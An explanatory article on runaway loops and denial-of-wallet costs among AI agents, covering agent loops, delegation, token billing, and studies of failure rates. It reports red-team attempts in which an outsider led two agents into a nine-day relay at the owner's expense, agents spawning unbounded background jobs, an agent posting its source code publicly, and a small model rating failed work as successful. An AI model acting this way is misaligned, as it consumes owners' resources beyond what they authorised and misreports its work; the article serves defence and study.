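# Resource exhaustion and runaway loops between AI agents

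## How AI agents run, call each other and are billed

Resource exhaustion between AI agents happens when agents use up money, machine time or shared capacity because they keep working, or keep one another working, after the work has stopped being useful. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result and chooses again. Each pass through the loop uses resources. An agent is in a runaway loop when the passes no longer serve the task and no effective limit will end them.

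Two agents can enter a runaway loop by accident, for instance by answering each other's thank-you messages. An attacker can also provoke a loop, or make each pass more expensive, so that the victim pays for unwanted computation. This is called denial of wallet. The usual defences are turn limits, budgets and circuit breakers, which monitor a running system and block further calls once it meets a set condition. Whether these defences work depends a good deal on how agents run, how they call each other and what providers charge for.

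### One agent's loop

Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, includes an example in which a writer agent produces a slogan for an eco-friendly electric vehicle and a reviewer agent criticises it. We first consider the writer alone, supposing that it can also search the web.

The program that runs the writer is called the host. It first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives in one call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the request for a slogan. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case perhaps a search for rival slogans. The model cannot run the search itself, so the host runs it, appends the results to the context and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each request in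 OpenAI's coding agent Codex is self-contained, so the host sends the accumulated history every time. The process repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The host treats that reply as the final answer and returns control to the user.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a coding example with four passes. In the first, Claude runs a project's tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it writes a sentence reporting the fix and makes no tool call, so the run ends.

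Anthropic uses "turn" to mean a single model call and the actions that follow from it. Bolin uses the same word for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of ten turns could therefore allow far more model calls under Bolin's definition than under Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition is more useful for questions of cost because each model call adds to the bill.

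In this common design, the model's own output determines when the run ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the host of its Copilot coding agent as "purely mechanical". If the model's output contains tool requests, the host executes them and calls the model again. The Strands Agents framework follows the same rule. According to Anthropic, a loop without limits runs until Claude finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-defined task but can take a long time for a request like "improve this codebase". That request includes no criterion for when the codebase would be good enough.

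Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study of agents' source code, that an exit that depends on the model's output is not a deterministic bound. A bound ends repetition whatever the model outputs, for example through a limit on the number of repetitions, time or spending. The writer agent will probably stop after a search or two, but nothing in the basic loop forces it to.

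Some hosts instead push the model to keep working. When GitHub's agent runs unattended, in autopilot mode, the host checks whether the model has explicitly marked the task as complete. If the model has stopped without doing so, even with an ordinary final answer, the host inserts a synthetic user message telling it to continue, and not to declare completion while it has open questions, unresolved errors or remaining steps. This makes sense for users who want a job finished overnight.

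A run need not stop when the model's context window fills up. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, where a token is a unit of text, often part of a word. GPT-6 Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. As the window fills, hosts such as Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now compact the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, then continue the run. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction, so an instruction such as "Stop after three drafts" could be lost.

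### Tools and untrusted text

Many of an agent's tools come from outside the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting them. A separate program, the MCP server, lists its tools with descriptions, which the host can load into the context. When the model calls one of these tools, the host forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the context. The server may belong to someone else, and Bolin notes that it can change its list of tools during a conversation. The sandbox that restricts Codex's own shell commands does not cover MCP tools.

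A tool's output goes into the same context as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. If the writer's search turns up a web page with a sentence aimed at AI agents, the model may act on it. Auth0's *Agentic Loops and Agent Graphs*, a blog post from a vendor of login software, argues that the risk is greater in a loop than in a single question and answer, because each tool call gives hostile text another chance to enter. A false premise that gets in early also stays in the context and shapes later steps.

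An attacker doesn't need access to the system to make an agent repeatedly call tools, retry or start more agents. In the threat model of Hou and colleagues, the attacker can only submit ordinary inputs, such as documents, links, issue reports or support tickets, and uses them to cause this repetition.

### How agents reach other agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or assign each other work. Delegation means that one agent gives a task to another. It takes several forms, which differ in who can stop the work.

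An orchestrator agent can split a task among workers, which can run at the same time. The number of workers or calls that one agent starts is its fan-out. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a worker, or subagent, as an isolated Claude instance with its own context window that does the work and returns only the result. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator cannot tell from the result alone how many model calls the worker made.

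OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways of bringing in a specialist agent. A manager agent can call the specialist as a tool, get an answer back and remain responsible for the reply to the user. In a handoff, control moves to the specialist, which gives the next reply. If a writer agent calls a reviewer agent as a tool, the reviewer's entire loop runs inside one of the writer's turns. If the writer hands off to the reviewer, the writer's part is over unless the developer has also allowed the reviewer to hand the job back.

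Microsoft's own version of the writer and reviewer is a group chat. Both agents see the full conversation, and a coordinating component picks the next speaker, here by alternating between them. In the printed sample, the writer proposes the slogan "Green Dreams, Zero Emissions". The reviewer calls it a little abstract and suggests "Pure Power, Zero Impact", which the writer adopts and the reviewer approves. The writer then sends a fifth message that only says thank you and repeats the slogan. It seems to be there because the only stopping rule in the accompanying code is a maximum of five turns.

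A second version in the same documentation ends the chat when the latest message comes from the reviewer and contains the letters "approve". The program does not interpret the rest of the sentence, so "I cannot approve this yet" would end the chat, but "Perfect, use it" would not. The developer has also kept a maximum count, now ten. Without it, the length of the chat would depend on the reviewer's choice of words.

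Anthropic's agent teams have less central control. A lead agent assigns the work, but its teammates, each with its own context, also message one another directly.

All of these arrangements normally have one owner, but agents can also exchange messages without sharing a host. Suppose the writer belongs to an advertising agency and the reviewer to the agency's client, and the two trade drafts by email or in a shared chat channel. Each host receives a message, starts a run, sends a reply and finishes correctly. Unless somebody has built a check that spans multiple messages, neither host can detect that this is the two-hundredth round. Each owner pays for its own agent's runs, including the processing of the other agent's messages.

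### What the owner pays for

Model providers charge mainly by the token. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each of three categories by a rate and adds the results:

charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Output is what the model generates, including any reasoning it produces before its answer. Input is the context the host sends. Cached input is the part of the context that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. The discount applies only if the new context begins with exactly the same text as the old one. An agent loop mostly adds text to the end of the context, so it usually qualifies, but changing the list of tools mid-conversation can break the match.

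Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave the following standard rates in late November 2026.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $8 | $10 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.20 | $1 |
| Output, per million tokens | $40 | $50 |
| Web search, per 1,000 searches | $10 | $10 |

Small models cost far less. Both companies sell one at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, though Anthropic's price is for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Long prompts can cost more. For example, GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates double once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

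Tool definitions and tool results count as input. Giving Claude a set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent opens a page. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is roughly 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. At Fable 5.2's input rate, the paper costs a dollar to read once. It then stays in the context, so the owner pays for it again with every later call, at the cached rate if caching works as intended.

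Anthropic and OpenAI bill machine time separately. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for running an agent on its own servers. OpenAI charges between $0.03 and $1.92, depending on memory, for a 20-minute session in a container, an isolated environment where the agent can run code. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58: $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for the machine. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about $0.43. Charges this small become serious only when they are repeated many times.

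The charge goes to the account whose credentials the host uses. That account usually belongs to the agent's operator, and often not to the person who typed the request. For example, when a stranger writes to a company's customer service agent, the company pays.

### What else runs out

Agents in one organisation usually draw on a common quota. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a maximum number of requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute that an organisation can use with each class of model, and its standard tiers cap monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000. An organisation that reaches its spending cap loses access until the next month begins, unless it obtains a higher limit. One looping agent could therefore shut out all the others. Administrators can reduce this risk by setting lower limits for individual workspaces, which are subdivisions of an account.

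The per-minute limit on input tokens generally excludes cached tokens, so an agent that keeps resending nearly the same context can send far more than the stated limit. If four-fifths of its input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens per minute allows 10 million.

A runaway agent can also fill up storage. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for files in its search tool after the first gigabyte, which is free, and files the agent leaves there keep costing money after it has been stopped. Hou and colleagues also list delay and occupied workers, which are the server processes that handle requests. A server has a limited number of workers, and one that is busy with a looping agent can't serve other users. The service is then slow or down for those users, even if the agent's tokens cost little.

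### Long runs and large teams in late 2026

Long agent runs are now a standard product. OpenAI offers a hosted service for long-running tasks that manages the agent and saves its progress. In July 2026, Microsoft released stable versions of its ready-made patterns for connecting agents (*Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0*, 2026). In one pattern, the developer supplies only a goal, a manager agent and some specialist agents, and the manager decides how the team should work.

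Scripts run the largest groups of agents. In Anthropic's dynamic workflows, meant for jobs like a migration across 500 files, Claude writes a program that directs many subagents at once. A single run can have up to 16 agents working at the same time and 1,000 in total, according to mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel*, a third-party guide. These limits don't show how many users come near them. Anthropic's documentation still listed agent teams as experimental and off by default.

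A host can no longer treat repetition as a sign of trouble. An agent that has run the same tests forty times may be one edit away from a fix or may be making no progress, and the host can't tell which from the count. A limit low enough to stop every pointless run early would also stop a 500-file migration halfway through.

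## What a runaway loop is and how it arises without an attacker

Hou and colleagues define a runaway loop, which they call an "infinite agentic loop", as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions with no effective bound to stop it. Repetition alone is not enough to define one, because an agent that reruns the same tests forty times may be doing its job.

A feedback path is a route by which the result of one pass triggers the next, as when search results are added to the context and sent back to the model. Costly actions include model calls, tool calls and starting other agents. An action is state-growing if it adds to persistent data, such as the message history, so that later passes have more to process. A bound is effective only if it applies to the path that repeats. For example, a ten-turn limit on a reviewer agent doesn't stop a writer agent from calling the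 reviewer any number of times.

This definition leaves out whether the repetition is useful. Hou and colleagues look for the problem in source code, so they exclude loops whose only fault is that the work makes no progress, which can't be seen in the code. Their definition therefore describes a defect in a program, and a program with this defect may run for years without trouble because the model happens to stop each time. The defect allows a runaway loop, which is an event that begins when an unbounded path keeps repeating after it has stopped serving the task.

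### Useful repetition, deadlock and other neighbours

The forty test runs are useful if the agent has changed the code between them. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, adopts a definition of "step repetition" that makes this distinction. An agent repeats a step when it retries something with equivalent actions although nothing material has changed since the earlier attempt. Some cases are still hard to classify. An agent waiting for a server to restart might be right to send the same request five times, because the change it needs will happen elsewhere.

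In a deadlock, every agent waits for another to act. The writer holds back its draft until it gets the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer waits for the draft. No agent calls a model, so there is no token bill, though the waiting processes may occupy memory and server workers. A deadlock becomes more expensive if the host wakes each agent every minute to check for updates.

In a livelock, the agents all act, usually in response to each other, but the work doesn't advance. The textbook example is two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. A writer that keeps restoring a comma and a reviewer that keeps removing it are also in a livelock. If no limit applies, they are in a runaway loop as well, whereas a ten-turn limit would stop them after ten wasted turns. Unlike a livelock, a runaway loop can involve a single agent, or agents that make good progress on something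 nobody wanted.

A language model can also get stuck within a single call, repeating the same phrase or the same piece of reasoning. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) cites research on both forms, including a finding that links looping in reasoning models to avoidance of harder but correct steps. The host plays no part in this repetition, which ends when the call reaches its maximum output length. A loop between calls could still follow if the host treats the cut-off text as a failure and tries again.

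Some agents are meant to run indefinitely. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a set phrase, which the software suppresses. The agent therefore runs 48 turns a day with no end date, and the owner may want all of them. Unlike in a runaway loop, a clock starts each turn at a fixed rate, regardless of what the model wrote last time, so the owner can estimate the daily cost in advance. It makes sense to limit such a service per run or per day, because a lifetime limit would eventually stop an agent that is meant to keep running.

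### Why there is no general test

Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can inspect any given agent and its task and always report correctly whether the run will end. This is true even for ordinary software. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. This program loops forever if the checker predicts that it will end, and ends if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

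An agent with access to a command line can write and run any program and choose its next step based on the result. A test that could always tell whether an agent will stop could therefore also tell whether any program will stop. Turing's argument that no such test exists assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for anyone to search. Agents are also hard to predict because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may end in one run and not in another, and because nobody knows beforehand what a website or a customer will send back.

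A limit on the number of passes removes the need to predict whether a run will finish. If the host adds one to a counter on every pass and stops at 50, the run has at most 50 passes whatever the model writes, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the host's code. The host also needs a time limit, because a tool that never returns could hold the run on pass 12 indefinitely. Reaching the pass limit does not show that the run would never have finished, since the host would also cut off a run that needed 51 passes.

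Hou and colleagues built an analyser that automates the reading. It turns an agent's code and settings into a graph, with points for model calls, tool calls and additions to the message history, and arrows showing which can lead to which. It then searches the graph for cycles and discards those that never reach a step that is costly or adds to the agent's state. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls the repetition and checks whether a bound covers the whole cycle. An exit doesn't count as a bound if it depends on the model's output, a tool's result or an error.

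The analyser can be wrong, for example when the limit is in a distant part of the code. But a person can usually determine whether a particular cycle has a limit by reading the code, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 cycles without an effective limit in public agent projects.

### How loops start by accident

Accidental loops rarely require any one agent to make a foolish decision. Two agents can start one just by being polite if their hosts call the model whenever a message arrives. A person would leave the last thank-you unanswered, but a model call normally produces some text, which the host sends on. Developers have to build in a way for agents to stay silent, as OpenClaw's did with the suppressed phrase for its half-hourly checks.

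An agent can announce that it is finished and still keep responding if it has no mechanism for stopping. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher berated an agent called Ash for naming people in a public post without their consent. Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no function for muting the channel or halting its own processing.

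In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the second phase, they added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel reserved for the agents. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been chatting all night and drifted from business into talk of "eternal transcendence".

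In the published excerpt, Cash proclaims an "ultimate final achievement". Claudius welcomes this as the ultimate final recognition and offers its own "ultimate final response and conclusion". It then lists a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, sales of $527 plus an "infinite pipeline", and 27 notes chronicling the journey. The agents word nearly every line as an ending, but each ending gives the other agent something to answer.

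Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this explains why they shared many blind spots. The shared model may also explain why neither changed the subject. Anthropic compares the episode to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its Claude 4 documentation. It eventually stopped the behavior with what it calls more aggressive prompting, which makes another such night less likely but doesn't limit the number of messages. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages or tokens the agents used on these nights, so the cost is unknown.

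In a team of agents, it may be that none is responsible for ending the task. Suppose the writer is instructed to improve the slogan in response to comments, and the reviewer is instructed to comment on every new slogan. Both can follow their instructions perfectly without either deciding that the slogan is finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that continues after the task is complete, in the worst case indefinitely. A host can make this more likely. For instance, GitHub's autopilot mode prompts a model to continue when it has finished the work but has not marked it as complete.

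Agents can delegate a task to one another in a circle. Suppose a customer asks a company's general agent why a refund is late, and the general agent hands the case to a refunds agent. The refunds agent finds that somebody must first confirm the customer's address, which is the general agent's job, so it hands the case back. If the general agent has instructions to pass on anything about refunds, the case goes round again. Each transfer is reasonable on its own. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 issue in which users of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, reported that switching on delegation had led to an infinite loop.

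*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) surveyed practitioners, several of whom reported problems specific to multi-agent systems, including circular task dependencies. Two agents that depend on each other's results will deadlock if each waits for the other before doing anything, which uses few resources. But if each responds to the missing result by assigning the work back to the other, they enter a loop in which every assignment requires at least one model call.

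A reviewer can keep a loop going by never approving the work. It may have instructions to criticise but no standard for approval, and a capable model can nearly always find something to criticise in a slogan. Or the standard may be impossible to meet, such as a requirement that a three-word slogan name the car, its range and its price.

The reviewer can also be an ordinary program. In LiteRAG, an open-source project that Hou and colleagues examined, a program prompts a model for a plan and then tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, or if a later step rejects the plan, the program prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. A model that makes the same formatting mistake every time would keep the loop running.

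Weak models can also be far too lenient when they judge work. On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its own 32 attempts as successful, when only one was. A reviewer that lenient would end the loop promptly but let bad work through, so a developer who makes the reviewer less strict to stop endless reviewing may replace one failure with another.

Failing tools cause loops because retrying is often the right response. A search that fails because of a brief network fault may work a second later. A request for a file that doesn't exist will fail every time, but the error messages can look similar, so the agent may repeat the request or reword it slightly. The host's code may also retry. Hou and colleagues found an example in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. If the model returns an empty reply without a tool call,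 the host adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. The host doesn't cap these retries, and each one lengthens the context.

An agent may also lose track of what it has tried. Suvarna and colleagues describe a failure they call "context-overflow looping", in which an agent that has reached its context limit proposes a supposedly new approach that is logically identical to one that already failed. This accounted for at most 2.8% of failed runs with the host used in their main experiments. But that host doesn't compact conversations, so the figure may not apply to products that do, where a summary could omit the failed attempt.

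Finally, an agent can mistake its own messages for somebody else's. In a shared chat channel, the host may pass every new message to the agent, including those the agent posted. If the agent doesn't recognise them as its own, it replies to them and can carry on a conversation with itself. This happened briefly to an agent called Flux in Shapira and colleagues' study.

### Four attempts to start a loop

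For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran several agents on OpenClaw for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email, files, a command line and Discord. The fourth case study, on loops, involved two agents, Ash and Flux, which both used the model Kimi K2.5.

The idea came from a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more. The agents were not in a closed loop, because the conversation needed a person to keep it going. The owner couldn't tell this from the number of messages alone.

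Shapira and colleagues set out to produce a real loop. Someone other than the agents' owner made four requests over Discord, all in plain language with no hidden instructions. The researchers count the request that succeeded as an attack because an outsider used up the owner's resources, but a careless colleague could have made the same requests.

In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, which a scheduled job had updated. It applied the request's stopping condition sensibly, checking at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes before declaring the files stable and stopping.

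The second request was for Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor that same file for staleness, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash avoided this circularity by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both programs were loops with no stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. It left the existing two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

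These background programs don't fit the definition neatly. They run forever, and the owner may have no use for them, but they don't call a model. Ash's own run was short and ended normally, so a turn limit or token budget on Ash would not have stopped the two programs from using the owner's machine.

In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux began mistaking its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It concluded that it was either one agent in two sessions or a fork from an identical workspace, and started posting its source code publicly to compare with its supposed twin. Ash diagnosed the mistake exactly but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

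The fourth attempt produced the long exchange. The researcher set up a relay in which each agent was to answer everything the other posted, give its own view, and end with a new question. The exchange began with a question about how agents coordinate. It lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when Shapira and colleagues wrote their account, which also mentions that the owner eventually intervened. The agents designed a coordination protocol and turned it into a skill, a reusable set of instructions for agents. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

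Sixty thousand tokens would cost only $3 at $50 per million, the late-2026 price of output from GPT-6 Astra. The true cost would be higher if the count covers only the messages and leaves out the context that the hosts sent with each call. The exchange was also slow, averaging under 7,000 tokens a day on the reported figure. The same instruction given to two agents that reply within seconds could cost far more.

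The relay fits most of the definition. Each message triggered the next, each reply required a model call and lengthened the history, the instruction had no end point, and no limit took effect in nine days. It is less clear whether the work still served the task. The agents arguably did exactly what the researcher had asked, since the request was only for thoughts and follow-up questions, and they kept producing them.

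But the owner's account paid for the conversation, which the owner hadn't asked for. If "the task" means what the paying party wants done, or has allowed someone else to request, then the relay was a runaway loop almost from the start and the skill was a by-product. If the owner had wanted an open-ended discussion about coordination, the same messages would have been a service running without a budget. Shapira and colleagues conclude more broadly from the skill that agents may use resources on goals nobody intended, even without an attacker. Usefulness is therefore a poor guide to whether a loop needs stopping, because an agent can nearly always point to some product of its work, and only the owner can say whether that product was worth having.

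The scheduled job is harder to classify. A timer starts it, like the half-hourly checks, but Flux created it to keep the relay going, and OpenClaw's scheduled jobs can start a new agent session each time they run. If this one did, it would have kept triggering model calls after the conversation stopped, even with no new messages to read, unless the job was also deleted.

The case study is a demonstration on one pair of agents with one model, and it does not show how often such loops happen. Two of the four attempts ended without help, one because Ash applied the stopping condition and one because Flux noticed its error. Software faults also caused scheduled tasks to fail often during the study, which may have made the agents look less persistent than they would have been otherwise.

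### How often agents repeat themselves or fail to stop

The most widely used figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways teams of agents fail. It draws on records of complete runs from systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, which simulate software companies, and AG2, a general framework for conversations between agents. Six expert annotators started without fixed categories and named each kind of failure as they found it in more than 150 records from five systems.

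Three annotators independently labelled the same five records and at first agreed poorly, scoring 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators agree completely. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions over three rounds, which raised the score to 0.88 and produced a list of 14 kinds of failure. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, apply the list automatically, and its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77.

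Two of the 14 kinds of failure directly concern loops. "Step repetition" means needlessly redoing completed steps, and "unaware of termination conditions" means failing to recognise that the work should end. The later version of the study covers more than 1,600 runs in seven frameworks. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures in that version, more than any other kind, and missed termination came third with 12.4%.

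These percentages are shares of all the failures that the annotators labelled, so 15.7% isn't the share of runs that contained repetition. They also don't measure runaway loops, because step repetition includes both an agent that repeats a search and then moves on and one that repeats it until it hits a limit.

Cemri and colleagues tested their systems with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old. They conjectured that better models wouldn't be enough to remove the failures, because many failures come from how the team of agents is organised, just as a badly structured company can fail with excellent staff. Clearer role descriptions and different team structures helped somewhat, with a gain of 15.6% for ChatDev, but many failures remained.

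Measurements from 2026 support half of that conjecture, though they come mostly from single agents. Suvarna and colleagues compared GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, with two small models on 100 command-line tasks. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled the failed runs. Step repetition was among the most frequent failures for all three models, but it was considerably more common in the small ones. Continuing after the task was done, or when the attempt was clearly futile, was about as common with the large model as with the small ones. This suggests that a more capable model repeats itself less but is no better at stopping when it should. Three models and one main set of tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the comparison covers only failed runs.

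Models of the same period can also differ widely in how often they repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the categories of Cemri and colleagues to agents carrying out investigations, counted 86 instances of step repetition for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. With Gemini-3-Flash, repetition was more common in successful runs (71%) than in failed ones (59%). Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem, and a control that treated every repeated step as the start of a runaway loop would have interrupted most of Gemini's successful runs.

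Agents can also waste effort without repeating themselves. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tested eight leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on tasks drawn from recordings of real command-line work. The best model solved 62.5% of them. In failed runs, models tended to use extra computation exploring the environment without getting closer to a solution. Each command might be new, so counting repeated steps would not detect the problem.

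In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when such runs go wrong by annotating 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign by around step 16. Successful and failed runs together averaged about 35 steps, so an agent could spend much of a run on work that would not succeed. The point of no recovery was identified in hindsight, from the fact that the agent did not recover, so it does not show whether the agent could have.

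None of these studies measures how often runaway loops occur among agents in everyday use. Benchmark runs normally have a step or time limit, so the records cannot show how long an agent would have continued without one. The studies also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Practitioners do encounter the problem. Respondents to the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* suggested treating resource exhaustion caused by an agent's own behaviour as a distinct kind of fault, with repeated actions, unnecessary tool calls and uncontrolled loops as examples.

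## How repetition turns into cost

A run of 100 model calls can cost nearly four times as much as a run of 50. The host resends the history with every call, so each call usually has a longer input than the one before. Delegation adds to the cost because every new agent starts its own growing conversation.

### One growing conversation

Suppose the model reads P tokens on the first call in a run, for the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each call then adds T tokens to the context, mainly tool results and the model's replies. The model reads P + T tokens on the second call, P + 2T on the third, and P + (N − 1)T on call N.

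The total has two parts. All N calls read the original P tokens, which makes N × P. The additions start at zero in the first call and reach N − 1 portions in the last, and the numbers from 0 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2. A run of N calls therefore reads

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers can inflate an agent's bill and uses the same formula. An attacker can raise either T or N, but both also rise by accident.

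Let P be 2,000 and T be 1,000. These are modest values, since Claude's browser tools alone would take up more than 2,000 tokens. In 50 calls, the agent reads 1,325,000 tokens, with 100,000 from the first part of the formula and 1,225,000 from the second. In 100 calls, it reads 5,150,000, or 3.9 times as many. Only 101,000 of those are new, and the rest is text the model has already received. In long runs, the second part is much larger than the first, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input.

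Zhang and colleagues observed this re-reading directly. They gave an agent a document search with three pages of results and padded some pages with 400 irrelevant tokens each. In one session only the first page was padded, yet each of the next three calls contained 404 to 407 more tokens than in a session without padding. In another session every page was padded, and the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then to 1,214. These are single sessions, but they show the steady growth that the formula assumes.

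At the standard rates of late November 2026, the input for the two runs would cost the following amounts.

| | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,325,000 | 5,150,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $10.60 | $41.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, full caching | $0.66 | $1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $13.25 | $51.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, full caching | $1.78 | $6.06 |

The rows for full caching assume that the owner pays the normal input rate the first time the model reads a token and the cached rate every time after that, with no storage surcharge. In the 50-call run, 51,000 tokens are new and 1,274,000 come from the cache.

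Caching makes the 50-call run on Fable 5.2 sixteen times cheaper, but the cost of re-reading cached text still grows quadratically with the number of calls. After about 80 calls, it exceeds the cost of reading new text, even at Fable's very low cached rate. The owner also loses most of the discount if the host waits so long between calls that the provider discards the stored text.

Output grows only in proportion to the number of calls, but it can be a large part of the bill when the input is well cached. If 200 of the 1,000 tokens added on each pass come from the model, 50 calls on Fable 5.2 produce 10,000 output tokens, which add $0.40. Reasoning can make the output cost much higher. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cost Management*, estimates that a task with 500 tokens of visible output might need 3,000 to 5,000 reasoning tokens on OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini models.

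The formula also applies to two agents in one conversation, like the writer and reviewer in Microsoft's group chat. Each call includes everything either agent has written, so N is the total number of calls by both. Caching is less effective here because the two contexts begin with different standing instructions. The provider can't reuse the writer's stored text for the reviewer, so each message counts as new text once for each agent.

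### Context limits and summaries

This growth ends when the context window is full. A host that cannot shorten the context must then stop. With the same P and T, GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens would fill up after about 1,050 calls, or roughly three hours at ten seconds per call. By then, the model would have processed about 550 million input tokens. Because OpenAI doubles its rates for long prompts, this input would cost about $10,700 without caching and $1,080 with it.

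Compaction keeps the total number of tokens read from growing with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the host replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever the context reaches 100,000 tokens. The context then takes about 90 calls to grow back to 100,000 tokens. An average call reads about 55,000 tokens, so the total grows in proportion to the number of calls. A thousand calls would read about 55 million tokens, plus about another million for the calls that write the summaries. Without compaction, the same thousand calls would read 501.5 million.

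On Fable 5.2 without caching, that is the difference between roughly $450 and $4,000. Compaction is worth having for a long job, but it also allows a runaway loop to continue indefinitely at a steady price per call.

The host could save more by deleting old tool results, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off on 12 tasks, using models from the providers Groq and Mistral. They compared three rules for old results. Under the first, the host kept every result in full. Under the second, it kept only the latest and replaced earlier ones with a marker recording where they came from. Under the third, an ordinary program in the host replaced old results with short summaries of the facts, without calling a model.

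Each task had two versions. In one, every new result repeated all the relevant facts so far, so the agent never had to look back. In the other, each step revealed a different record that the task required. The researchers ran each version with three rules and two providers, for a total of 144 independent sessions.

When results repeated the facts, keeping the full history cost 35.9% more than deletion and 30.0% more than summaries on Mistral, and 22.3% and 21.2% more, respectively, on Groq. These figures include the discount for cached input.

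When the agent needed history that had been deleted, it succeeded on only 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. With summaries, it succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. With the full history, it succeeded on at least 10 with each.

The extra cost from quadratic growth depends on the length of the run. With the values of P and T used above, the model reads 14,000 tokens over four calls if the host keeps every result and 11,000 if it keeps only the latest, so the full history adds 27%. Over 50 calls the figures are 1,325,000 and 149,000, or about nine times as many tokens with the full history. The measured increases of a fifth to a third are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a long run.

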